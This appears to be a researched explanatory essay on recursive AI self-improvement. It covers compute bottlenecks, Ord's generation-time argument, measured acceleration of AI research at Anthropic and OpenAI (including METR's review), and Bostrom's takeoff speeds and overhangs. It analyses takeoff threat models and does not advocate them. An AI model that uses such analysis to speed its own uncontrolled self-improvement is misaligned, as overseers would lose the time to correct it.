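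Neither estimate deserves much weight. If raw compute were the right measure, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The version that counts large experiments depends more on poor data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't matter, because the method uses only changes. But a constant fraction means that one of this version's two inputs, the number of large experiments a company could run, never changed.

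### A milder limit can be enough

Experiments take up most of the computing power that companies use for research and development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of released models. They report similar estimates for Chinese companies. Companies evidently find experiments well worth paying for, but these estimates don't show how they would manage with a hundred times the labour and the same number of chips.

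Compute doesn't have to be a strict bottleneck to prevent an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill consider the borderline case, in which σ is 1, and guess that about two thirds of research spending goes on compute and one third on researchers. A hundredfold increase in labour then raises research effort only 4.6-fold, and r has to be divided by three. Their central estimates of r for three areas of AI ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The division lowers that range to 0.4 to 0.6, so progress would slow down even with AI doing all the research.

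This calculation may be too pessimistic, because better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If doubling efficiency halved the compute per experiment, the same chips could support twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers, and there would be no reason to reduce r. But that wouldn't help if a useful experiment always needed, say, a hundredth of the compute used to train the largest model. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models.

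### Algorithms that need large computers

The history of language models suggests that small experiments can miss a lot. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made the initial training of these models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed individual improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute.

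They then trained models of several sizes to compare the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 training budgets and could account for a 3,360-fold total gain. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed a factor of 3.7. Both gains grow with scale, and together they make up 88% of the total, measured in doublings. For a model trained with 10^16 operations, about a millionth of a large 2023 budget, all the progress since the LSTM might amount to only a 20-fold gain.

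If future improvements follow this pattern, a company with a fixed stock of chips would gain much less from new algorithms than companies have so far. It might also overlook the best ones, because an algorithm can do no better than the old one in a small test, or even do worse, and still be far better at full scale.

The finding also casts doubt on estimates of r from past progress. If training runs keep growing for a year in which nobody has a new idea, the transformer's lead over the LSTM still grows, so anyone using the LSTM as a baseline will conclude that algorithms have improved. In one extrapolation, the efficiency of a series of models rises by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers. Some of the measured return to research may therefore come from buying more chips.

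These results themselves come from small experiments. The largest model had 29 million weights, so the 2023 figures depend on a very long extrapolation. More careful tuning of the LSTMs might also narrow the gap. The study leaves out most improvements in training data and everything since 2023, including models that reason at length.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress has favoured large models, but their explanation is less discouraging for self-improvement. Companies were buying more chips every year, so they had much more reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale than for ones that make the most of a small computer. If the supply of chips were fixed, researchers would look for the second kind, as academics with small budgets already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many good small-scale algorithms there are to find.

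### Choosing better experiments

Better researchers may also need fewer experiments. A hundred extra copies of an average researcher would mostly add to the queue for chips, whereas one much better researcher might see that half the experiments in the queue aren't worth running. Whitfill and Wu treated all labour as equally good, so their estimates can't capture this difference.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measured skill at proposing experiments and interpreting their results. It gave 20 AI models and 24 human experts eight research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The same AI programmer ran every experiment, so differences in participants' coding skill didn't matter. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours, and the paper compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem.

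The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so a result that took them 23 hours on the chip would take the model about 10. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. These results are good evidence that judgement can replace some compute. A 2.3-fold improvement is equivalent to about eight months of growth in the world's AI hardware, without any extra chips.

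The gain may be smaller in real AI research. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much compute they used, doubled only every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI check 540 of the models' solutions against the research literature, and none contained a new component, nor did any of the experts' solutions. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, although with so few problems this could be chance.

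The tasks also fit on one chip, and scoring an answer usually took less than ten minutes. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an AI with good judgement could spot an idea that works only in a very large model. To do that, the AI would have to predict results that take a lot of computing power or time to check. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a simpler version of this skill by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. The models' errors have fallen about halfway from those of a naive guess to the minimum set by random variation. Reliable predictions let researchers run fewer experiments.

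### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and existing data and now need experiments. They suggest giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much each group discovers. If groups with a tenth of the compute found nearly as much, labour and compute would look like substitutes. They also want researchers to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones, and to measure how much progress comes from better data.

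A full-size test would need as much compute as training a leading model, so very few organisations could run one. Ho and Whitfill also warn that experiments might not settle the question, since people could interpret the results using a flawed theory. Cunningham and colleagues suggest saving money by using AI agents instead of human researchers.

Parts of this programme now exist. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and transformers is a small version of the test across scales. Jaffe and Sherburn did the reverse of the budget experiment, keeping compute fixed and changing the researcher. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment that would suit the budget experiment. An AI agent has to generate data, train models and test them within a set budget, which experimenters can change while keeping everything else the same. But in September 2026, Chan and colleagues still described the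 evidence on compute as mixed.

### Waiting for results

Even unlimited chips wouldn't eliminate waiting time in research. Ho and Whitfill point out that no number of brilliant researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. More chips would let researchers run more experiments at once, but they would still have to wait for one set of results before using it to plan the next.

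Chan and colleagues think the most important wait is for training runs, which can take three months or more. Suppose developing a new model takes nine months of research followed by three months of training. If AI did the research a hundred times as fast, the whole process would take 3.1 months instead of twelve, and speeding up the research further couldn't bring it below three.

Developers can partly avoid this wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, when a small change takes hours or days. They can also use a gain in training efficiency to finish training sooner instead of making a larger model. Chan and colleagues say that it is unclear how far either approach can go, and that there is no direct evidence of how much these waits would slow an intelligence explosion.

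### Why growth without limit needs shorter rounds

Ord analyzes how waiting affects an intelligence explosion. Each improvement has to go through a whole round of development before it can help with the next one, and Ord calls the length of this round the generation time. The usual equations leave out this delay and treat each improvement as taking effect immediately, like continuously compounded interest.

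This makes a large difference when recalcitrance is falling. If intelligence starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square, it becomes infinite after one year. If the system instead adds its gains once a month, with each gain equal to a twelfth of the square of its current intelligence, its intelligence is 6.9 after a year, 311 after sixteen months and about 5.9 million after eighteen. Growth is still very fast, but intelligence is finite at every date.

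Ord proves that this is true in general. A system can make only a finite number of steps if every step takes at least some minimum time, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. For growth without limit by a fixed date, two conditions have to hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds, added together, must come to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds, added together, must have no limit.

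A system that improves itself in rounds can become infinitely intelligent by some date only if it completes infinitely many rounds by then, and making each round shorter than the last doesn't guarantee this. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the first ten take 2.9 years, the first thousand 7.5 years and the first million 14.4 years. The total grows without limit, so the system completes only finitely many rounds by any date, and its intelligence stays finite however much it gains in each one. If each round takes half as long as the last, the total time is finite, and even gains that shrink from round to round can add up to infinity in that time, as long as they don't shrink too quickly.

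Generation time differs from doubling time, which is the time a system takes to become twice as capable. If a system improves by a larger and larger percentage in each monthly round, its doubling time shrinks towards zero, but its generation time is still a month. Monthly growth that rises from 10% to 20% to 30% is therefore faster than exponential, but it does not reach infinity by any finite date. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and reinforcement learning.

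### Solomonoff's series with a minimum step

Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, meets both of Ord's conditions. The table shows what happens if no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because people need that long to build and test the new machines.

| Doubling | Length without a minimum | Finished after | Length with a one-month minimum | Finished after |
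|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2nd | 12 months | 36 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 42 months | 6 months | 42 months |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 46.5 months | 1.5 months | 46.5 months |
| 6th | 23 days | 47.3 months | 1 month | 47.5 months |
| 10th | 34 hours | 47.95 months | 1 month | 51.5 months |
| 20th | 2 minutes | Just under 48 months | 1 month | 61.5 months |

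The two series are identical for the first five doublings, so nobody could tell them apart during the first 46 months. After four years, the machines with a minimum step are 64 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast. From then on, their speed doubles every month.

A one-month minimum for each round therefore prevents infinite growth without making the process slow. Speed still rises about 4,000-fold a year, and the machines become a million times as fast, after twenty doublings, only about fourteen months later than in Solomonoff's version. In practice, how short the rounds can become matters much more than whether growth is infinite in theory.

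### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero, and describes how an intelligence explosion might go if they can't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each generation of AI is twice as efficient as the last. While people do all the research, a generation takes a year and growth is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, generations shorten to ten months, then seven, four and two, so growth is faster than exponential. Once AI does all the work, and training and testing can't go any faster, every generation takes a month. Growth is exponential again, but efficiency now doubles every month instead of every year. Finally the gains run out and progress levels off.

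If there is room for a further millionfold improvement, monthly doublings would use it up in about twenty months, so the period of rapid progress could be short.

Steady exponential growth depends on each round bringing the same percentage gain, which means an r of 1 in the research equation. If r were lower, progress would start to slow long before it reached a ceiling. If each round added only a fixed amount, progress would become linear. Ord considers a constant percentage quite plausible but doesn't claim to know that it will hold.

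Ord also warns that progress could be dangerously fast even without these changes in shape. If AI made the present trend run ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Where progress could level off

Ord lists several limits that a self-improving AI system might reach long before perfect rationality, which people often assume is where an intelligence explosion would end.

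The best possible neural network may be far less capable than some other kind of AI running on the same computer, and the best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows. A system that improved only within today's methods could get stuck at either limit. Its training data might also contain too little about things people rarely write down, leaving it mediocre at them even if it is brilliant at mathematics. Progress could stop earlier if the AI that starts the process isn't good enough to find the next improvement.

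Perfect reasoning would have limits too. A perfect chess player can still lose after starting without a queen, and no amount of thought can make the weather predictable months ahead. Even the most intelligent system could learn many facts about the world only by doing experiments.

These ceilings differ greatly, so two intelligence explosions might end at different levels. Some ceilings could also be temporary. A system stuck at the limit of neural networks might eventually find a better kind of AI, just as an agent that had been improving only its scaffold made further gains from switching to a newer model.

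### How often machines and people can improve

A short generation time is a separate advantage from low recalcitrance, because a long time may pass before even an easy gain can help produce the next one. A human generation takes about 25 years. If an AI company could complete a round of improvement every three months, it would complete a hundred rounds in that time. If each round made its systems 3% more capable on whatever scale the company used, they would end up about 19 times as capable on that scale.

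This comparison is fair to individual brains but not to human society, which can invent a better tool or teaching method and put it to use within a few years. A three-month round of AI improvement is perhaps ten or twenty times faster than that. Much of AI's advantage over society would therefore have to come from even shorter rounds.

Some rounds of improvement are fast, such as those that improve scaffolds, but they change only part of the system. Ord expects these fast loops to run out of improvements quickly if the rest of the system stays the same. A company can repeat a fast loop many times while it waits for a slow one to finish, but once the fast loop stops producing improvements, the speed of further progress depends on the slow one.

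How long each round of improvement takes therefore depends on which steps turn out to be necessary. If better software is enough, a round could take days or weeks. If AI also needs larger training runs, a round will take months, or years if it has to wait for new data centres. If progress requires developing a successor to today's chip-making machines, which Ord expects to take decades, a round would last about as long as a human generation unless AI could speed up that work too.

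## How much AI is speeding up AI research so far

AI companies now publish figures on how much their own models speed up their research, ranging from less than twofold to twelvefold. Much of the spread comes from measuring different things. An engineer can write eight times as much code without finishing eight times as many projects, and a researcher who gets twice as much done still has to wait for training runs. It therefore helps to distinguish the amount of code written, the share of tasks that AI agents complete, the productivity of researchers, and the pace at which models become more capable. Only the last of these corresponds to the rate of change in Bostrom's equation.

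### Code written

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic report that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day into its shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the merged code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

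Favaro and Clark say the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. AI may use more lines to do the same job. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, cites a trial from early 2025 in which developers' code was between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. People also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write by hand. One example at METR was a tool for drawing a project's tasks and how they depend on each other.

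Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the recent rise, though. Code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times. AI already wrote most of the code when that rise began, and newer models don't seem to write much wordier code.

### Tasks completed

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company also says that its agents do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do, according to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

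OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave more detailed numbers in November. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

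How much time an agent saves depends on its success rate and on how long it takes to explain the task and check the result. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, explaining and checking take half an hour, and the person has to do the whole task whenever the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, the task takes 2.8 hours on average, so the agent is barely worth using. At 46% it takes 2.1 hours, about 1.4 times as fast as working without the agent, and at 79% it takes 1.1 hours. The half hour is invented, but the example shows why the rise from 23% to 46% could matter more than it sounds, and why the gains may be concentrated in a few kinds of work.

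Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, so the success rate could rise because they learn what agents are good at, or stay flat because they hand over harder work as agents improve. OpenAI says that agents are taking on increasingly complex tasks, so the rate may understate the agents' progress. But people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these figures.

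### Researcher productivity

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's trial in early 2025, 16 open-source developers did some tasks with AI and others without, chosen at random. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. The slowdown is out of date, since the developers used models from around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Kwa attributes part of their misjudgement to inexperience with AI. Developers have since become so attached to AI that METR could not run a randomised trial to measure the current gain. The early 2025 trial is still a reason to distrust self-reports, which make up most of the available evidence.

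Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, and asked separately how AI affected their speed and the value of their work. The two can differ. For example, AI might build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may add little value to the project. The median worker reported being three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded.

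Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people answered tenfold or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. Respondents also put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3-fold, close to what the developers in the trial wrongly believed at the time. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not be typical.

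Anthropic's staff report much larger gains, with a median of fourfold in March 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, staff were saying in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

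The meaning of a fourfold gain is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a strict definition, under which AI makes staff four times as productive if the company would be equally happy to lose all its AI tools and have every employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had achieved this.

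### Estimating productivity from code

Kwa calculates how much an eightfold increase in code raises researchers' productivity, without relying on self-reports. Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps only with coding. In the borderline case, where the elasticity of substitution (σ) between code and other work is 1, output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of other work. Eight times the code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

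The total gain hardly depends on σ. If code is a poor substitute for other work (σ = ½), researchers have little use for more of it and spend less of their time coding. Producing eight times as much code would then require AI to make them 23 times as fast at coding, and the time freed for other work brings the total gain to 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute (σ = 2), researchers spend 83% of their time coding, so a 4.8-fold speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much code, and the total gain is 2.91-fold.

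The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code, the gain falls from 2.8 to between 2.3 and 2.7. It falls to about 2 if AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, which is a rough central estimate from the 2025 trial. But AI surely helps with some work besides coding, and a 1.3-fold gain there would raise the original 2.8 to 3.2.

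Kwa settles on about 2.5 from coding agents alone, but says others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, which they may not do if coding with AI is more enjoyable than their other work.

Because research also depends on compute, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests that progress in AI software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

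R&D compute here is the computing power researchers use to test ideas. The table shows what each productivity estimate would mean if R&D compute stayed on its previous trend.

| Gain in researcher productivity | Basis | Implied speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 to 2 times | METR's survey of technical workers | 1.2 to 1.5 times |
| 2.5 times | Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code | 1.7 times |
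| 4 times | Anthropic's staff, March 2026 | 2.1 times |
| 12 times | Anthropic's staff, October 2026 | 3.9 times |

The exponents are guesses, but they help explain how Anthropic could report eight times as much code while saying in April that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR to review its internal data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI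 use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, and METR did not ask to test unreleased ones.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if somebody can state the goal clearly and check the result. For its main measurement, METR compared how quickly scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. It dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees could use it.

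| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made almost two years of progress in a year. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes largely from different assumptions about how hard the tests are, and Brinsa notes that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers could mean that the main analysis underrates Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Models also score close to the maximum on many of the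 benchmarks.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Based on public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The newer internal models make a lasting change more plausible.

In interviews about the acceleration, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Researchers also described "signs of life" from models doing parts of the work alone, but AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious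 bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's progress is now 1.9 times its old pace, it would be about 1.2 times that pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but is substantially uncertain about AI's share. It thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff also disagree with one another about AI's share.

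### What Anthropic kept private

Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic told METR they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check, but agreed with many of its conclusions. He wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research by an amount that is hard to determine.

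That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on the judgement of one small team. Bot Mutiny reports two other complications. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of the team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

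The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly double the pace of progress. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause of the speed-up (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, and METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97x speed-up.

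In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

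### A late arrival at Anthropic

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning could explain why Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025, without any help from coding agents. OpenAI's models showed a very similar change in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length and its models started improving about twice as fast. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024, so the company may simply have benefited from this training later than OpenAI.

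This explanation fits the public scores well. If agents had caused Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI should have sped up a second time, since its researchers also use agents heavily. As nostalgebraist reads the scores, each company has sped up only once. The explanation is also compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered a lot in late 2025. METR claims that AI has since become the main cause, based partly on evidence that nostalgebraist can't see.

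A single year of scores isn't enough to separate the two explanations, but more data should help. A late switch to a better training method would probably produce one lasting increase in the pace of progress, while help from AI should grow as the models improve, so progress would keep getting faster.

### Counting the computing power

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (28 November 2026), Tadepalli accepted that research had sped up but argued that AI accounted for less than half of the speedup. METR had ruled out training compute as the cause, but not R&D compute. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so a sensible company also gives them more R&D compute.

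Tadepalli applies Greenblatt's formula to a case in which AI doubles researchers' productivity and Anthropic responds by doubling its R&D compute relative to the old path. The gain in labour multiplies the pace of software progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the extra compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37. Together they double the pace, with 55% of the effect (measured in doublings) coming from AI and 45% from compute. If AI and the compute bought in response to it account for METR's 80%, then AI itself contributes 44%, compute 36%, and other causes the remaining 20%.

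The argument's weakness is that Tadepalli infers the growth in R&D compute from Anthropic's incentives. Chips are scarce, so to expand R&D a company may have to take them from customers or from training its next model. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, AI could deserve 80% of the credit, contrary to Tadepalli's result, only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the increase in compute that is optimal under the model. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe because Anthropic constantly reconsiders how to use its chips. One of the researchers METR interviewed did say that the limits were now "ideas & compute" rather than code.

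METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made them more useful, AI is also a cause of that part of the acceleration. But self-sustaining acceleration has to continue with a fixed supply of computing power, so Tadepalli is right to count the chips separately when assessing whether acceleration can sustain itself. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its old level, AI's 44% share of the increase would by itself have raised it to only about 1.4 times that level.

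### More effort or less resistance

A doubled pace of progress could mean that optimization power doubled, that recalcitrance halved, or some mixture of the two. Most of the evidence points to more optimization power. Agents write code and run experiments that people would otherwise have done themselves or skipped. This adds to the work going into the next model but doesn't make any given improvement easier to find.

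Recalcitrance even rises in Cotra's calculation. Training compute contributes to capability and hasn't grown faster than before, so software must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and compute keeps growing as before, labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the productivity gain needed by now is about tenfold. This is close to the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls, but both estimates are too rough for the match to mean much.

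If R&D compute grew in step with productivity, as Tadepalli supposes, much smaller gains would be enough. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers who were two to three times as productive and had two to three times the compute would improve software two to three times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That agrees with Kwa's estimate of 2.5 and doesn't require anyone at Anthropic to be working ten times as fast. The research loop would still be well short of sustaining itself. With 2.5 in place of the staff's fourfold figure, the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues implies that each point on the capability index would have raised research productivity by about 6%, while they think the loop needs 15%.

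Only nostalgebraist's explanation implies that recalcitrance fell. If Anthropic adopted a better way of training its models to reason, the same amount of research would have produced larger gains, at least until that method ran out of easy improvements. To find out how much of the acceleration came from this, outsiders would need to know how fast Anthropic's algorithms have been improving and how much compute went into improving them. METR saw estimates of the company's algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them.

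## What this implies for the speed of takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6* describes Bostrom's three categories of takeoff: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days). A slow takeoff would give governments time to pass laws and correct their mistakes, while in a fast one people could rely only on preparations they had already made. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely, but doesn't rule out a slow one.

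The length of a takeoff depends on recalcitrance, but also on how far the AI has to improve and how quickly it is improving at the start. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) notes that most people who expect an intelligence explosion have in mind a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings, would take under different assumptions.

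| Assumption | Time for a thousandfold gain | Bostrom's category |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2% a year | 349 years | Slow |
| A doubling every two years | 20 years | Slow |
| Return to research (r) of 0.8, first doubling in six months | 8.3 years | Moderate |
| Return to research of 1.2, first doubling in six months | 3.8 years | Moderate |
| Bostrom's example of falling recalcitrance | 17.9 months | Moderate |
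| A doubling every 17 hours | 1 week | Fast |

The two rows with a return to research measure algorithmic efficiency, which isn't the same as intelligence. Still, both give a moderate takeoff, even though progress slows in one and accelerates in the other. So someone who thinks AI will keep getting harder to improve could still expect takeoff to last years rather than decades, unless progress reaches a limit or computing power runs short.

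A fast takeoff needs much more than falling recalcitrance. If capability doubled every 17 hours, there would be no time to train a large model between doublings, because training takes weeks or months. Most of the gain would have to come from an overhang, which is an existing resource that the AI could suddenly start to use.

### Bostrom's case for a short takeoff

Bostrom argues that recalcitrance will probably fall, or at least not rise, when AI reaches human level. One reason is a possible hardware overhang. If the first human-level program ran on modest computers, its owners could multiply its hardware many times over by buying more computers. Another is a content overhang. A program that had just learned to understand text could quickly learn much more by reading the whole internet.

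There might also be only one missing insight. If researchers had every other part of a working mind, finding it could turn a useless system into a brilliant one overnight. Bostrom adds that progress could speed up when one part of a system overtakes another. Suppose a program solves problems using either hand-written rules, which improve slowly, or general reasoning, which starts out worse but improves quickly. Its overall performance improves slowly until the reasoning overtakes the rules, and then improves quickly.

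Bostrom also expects optimization power to rise. Human-level AI would attract money and researchers, and after the crossover the system would do most of the work of improving itself.

Katja Grace's reconstruction shows that the argument needs further assumptions. The ratio of effort to recalcitrance must stay high until the crossover, and either this high ratio must itself produce explosive growth or the crossover must be close. Recalcitrance must also not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. Grace doesn't think the argument works, and considers the assumption about explosive growth or a close crossover the most controversial.

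### What happened to the overhangs

Grace replies that developers would use the resources in these overhangs on the way to human-level AI. They can buy more chips without the help of a human-level AI, and a system that reads very fast would probably have read most of the internet while it was learning to read. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes the same point about hardware, arguing that anyone who expects an overhang must expect AI researchers to pass up available gains.

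Grace was mostly right. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes the best language models of 2019 as barely coherent. By early 2023 the best models had absorbed much of the internet and had more general knowledge than any living person. But they were not superintelligent, and they did little better than random guessing on science questions that required a lot of reasoning.

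Developers also added hardware gradually. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation used in leading training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, was 100,000 to a million times greater for GPT-4 than for GPT-2, released about four years earlier. An increase of that size in a single week would have created a frightening overhang. Training runs may have room to grow another 10,000-fold before they run short of power, but companies have to build that capacity first.

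The closest thing to a late insight has been training models to reason at length, mostly through reinforcement learning. This also created a small overhang, because developers already had the chips to let models think for longer. By March 2025 the best models outscored experts with doctorates on science questions that had been too hard for models two years earlier. This very large gain took two years, though, and on Epoch AI's capability index it appears as faster progress rather than a single huge jump.

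A commenter in Grace's reading group offers a better argument for a sudden change. If a machine is already faster than people, remembers more and has read more, it becomes superhuman overall as soon as the quality of its reasoning reaches human level. Using up the overhangs early makes such a sudden change more likely, because it gives the machine its other advantages first.

Something like this is happening, but one skill at a time. Models have solved famous problems in mathematics while still struggling to learn from experience in a board game. This unevenness also makes it hard to say when takeoff begins. If human level means outscoring experts on science questions, AI reached it by March 2025, and takeoff has already lasted too long to be fast. But takeoff hasn't started if human level means matching people at everything, including learning on the job.

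Some unused capacity remains. A company whose model suddenly became an excellent researcher could move chips from serving customers to research almost immediately. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that if all the world's AI hardware ran models of GPT-5's ability, it could do the work of only about 100 million people. That would still be an enormous addition to AI research, which makes this the overhang most worth worrying about. But the AI researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

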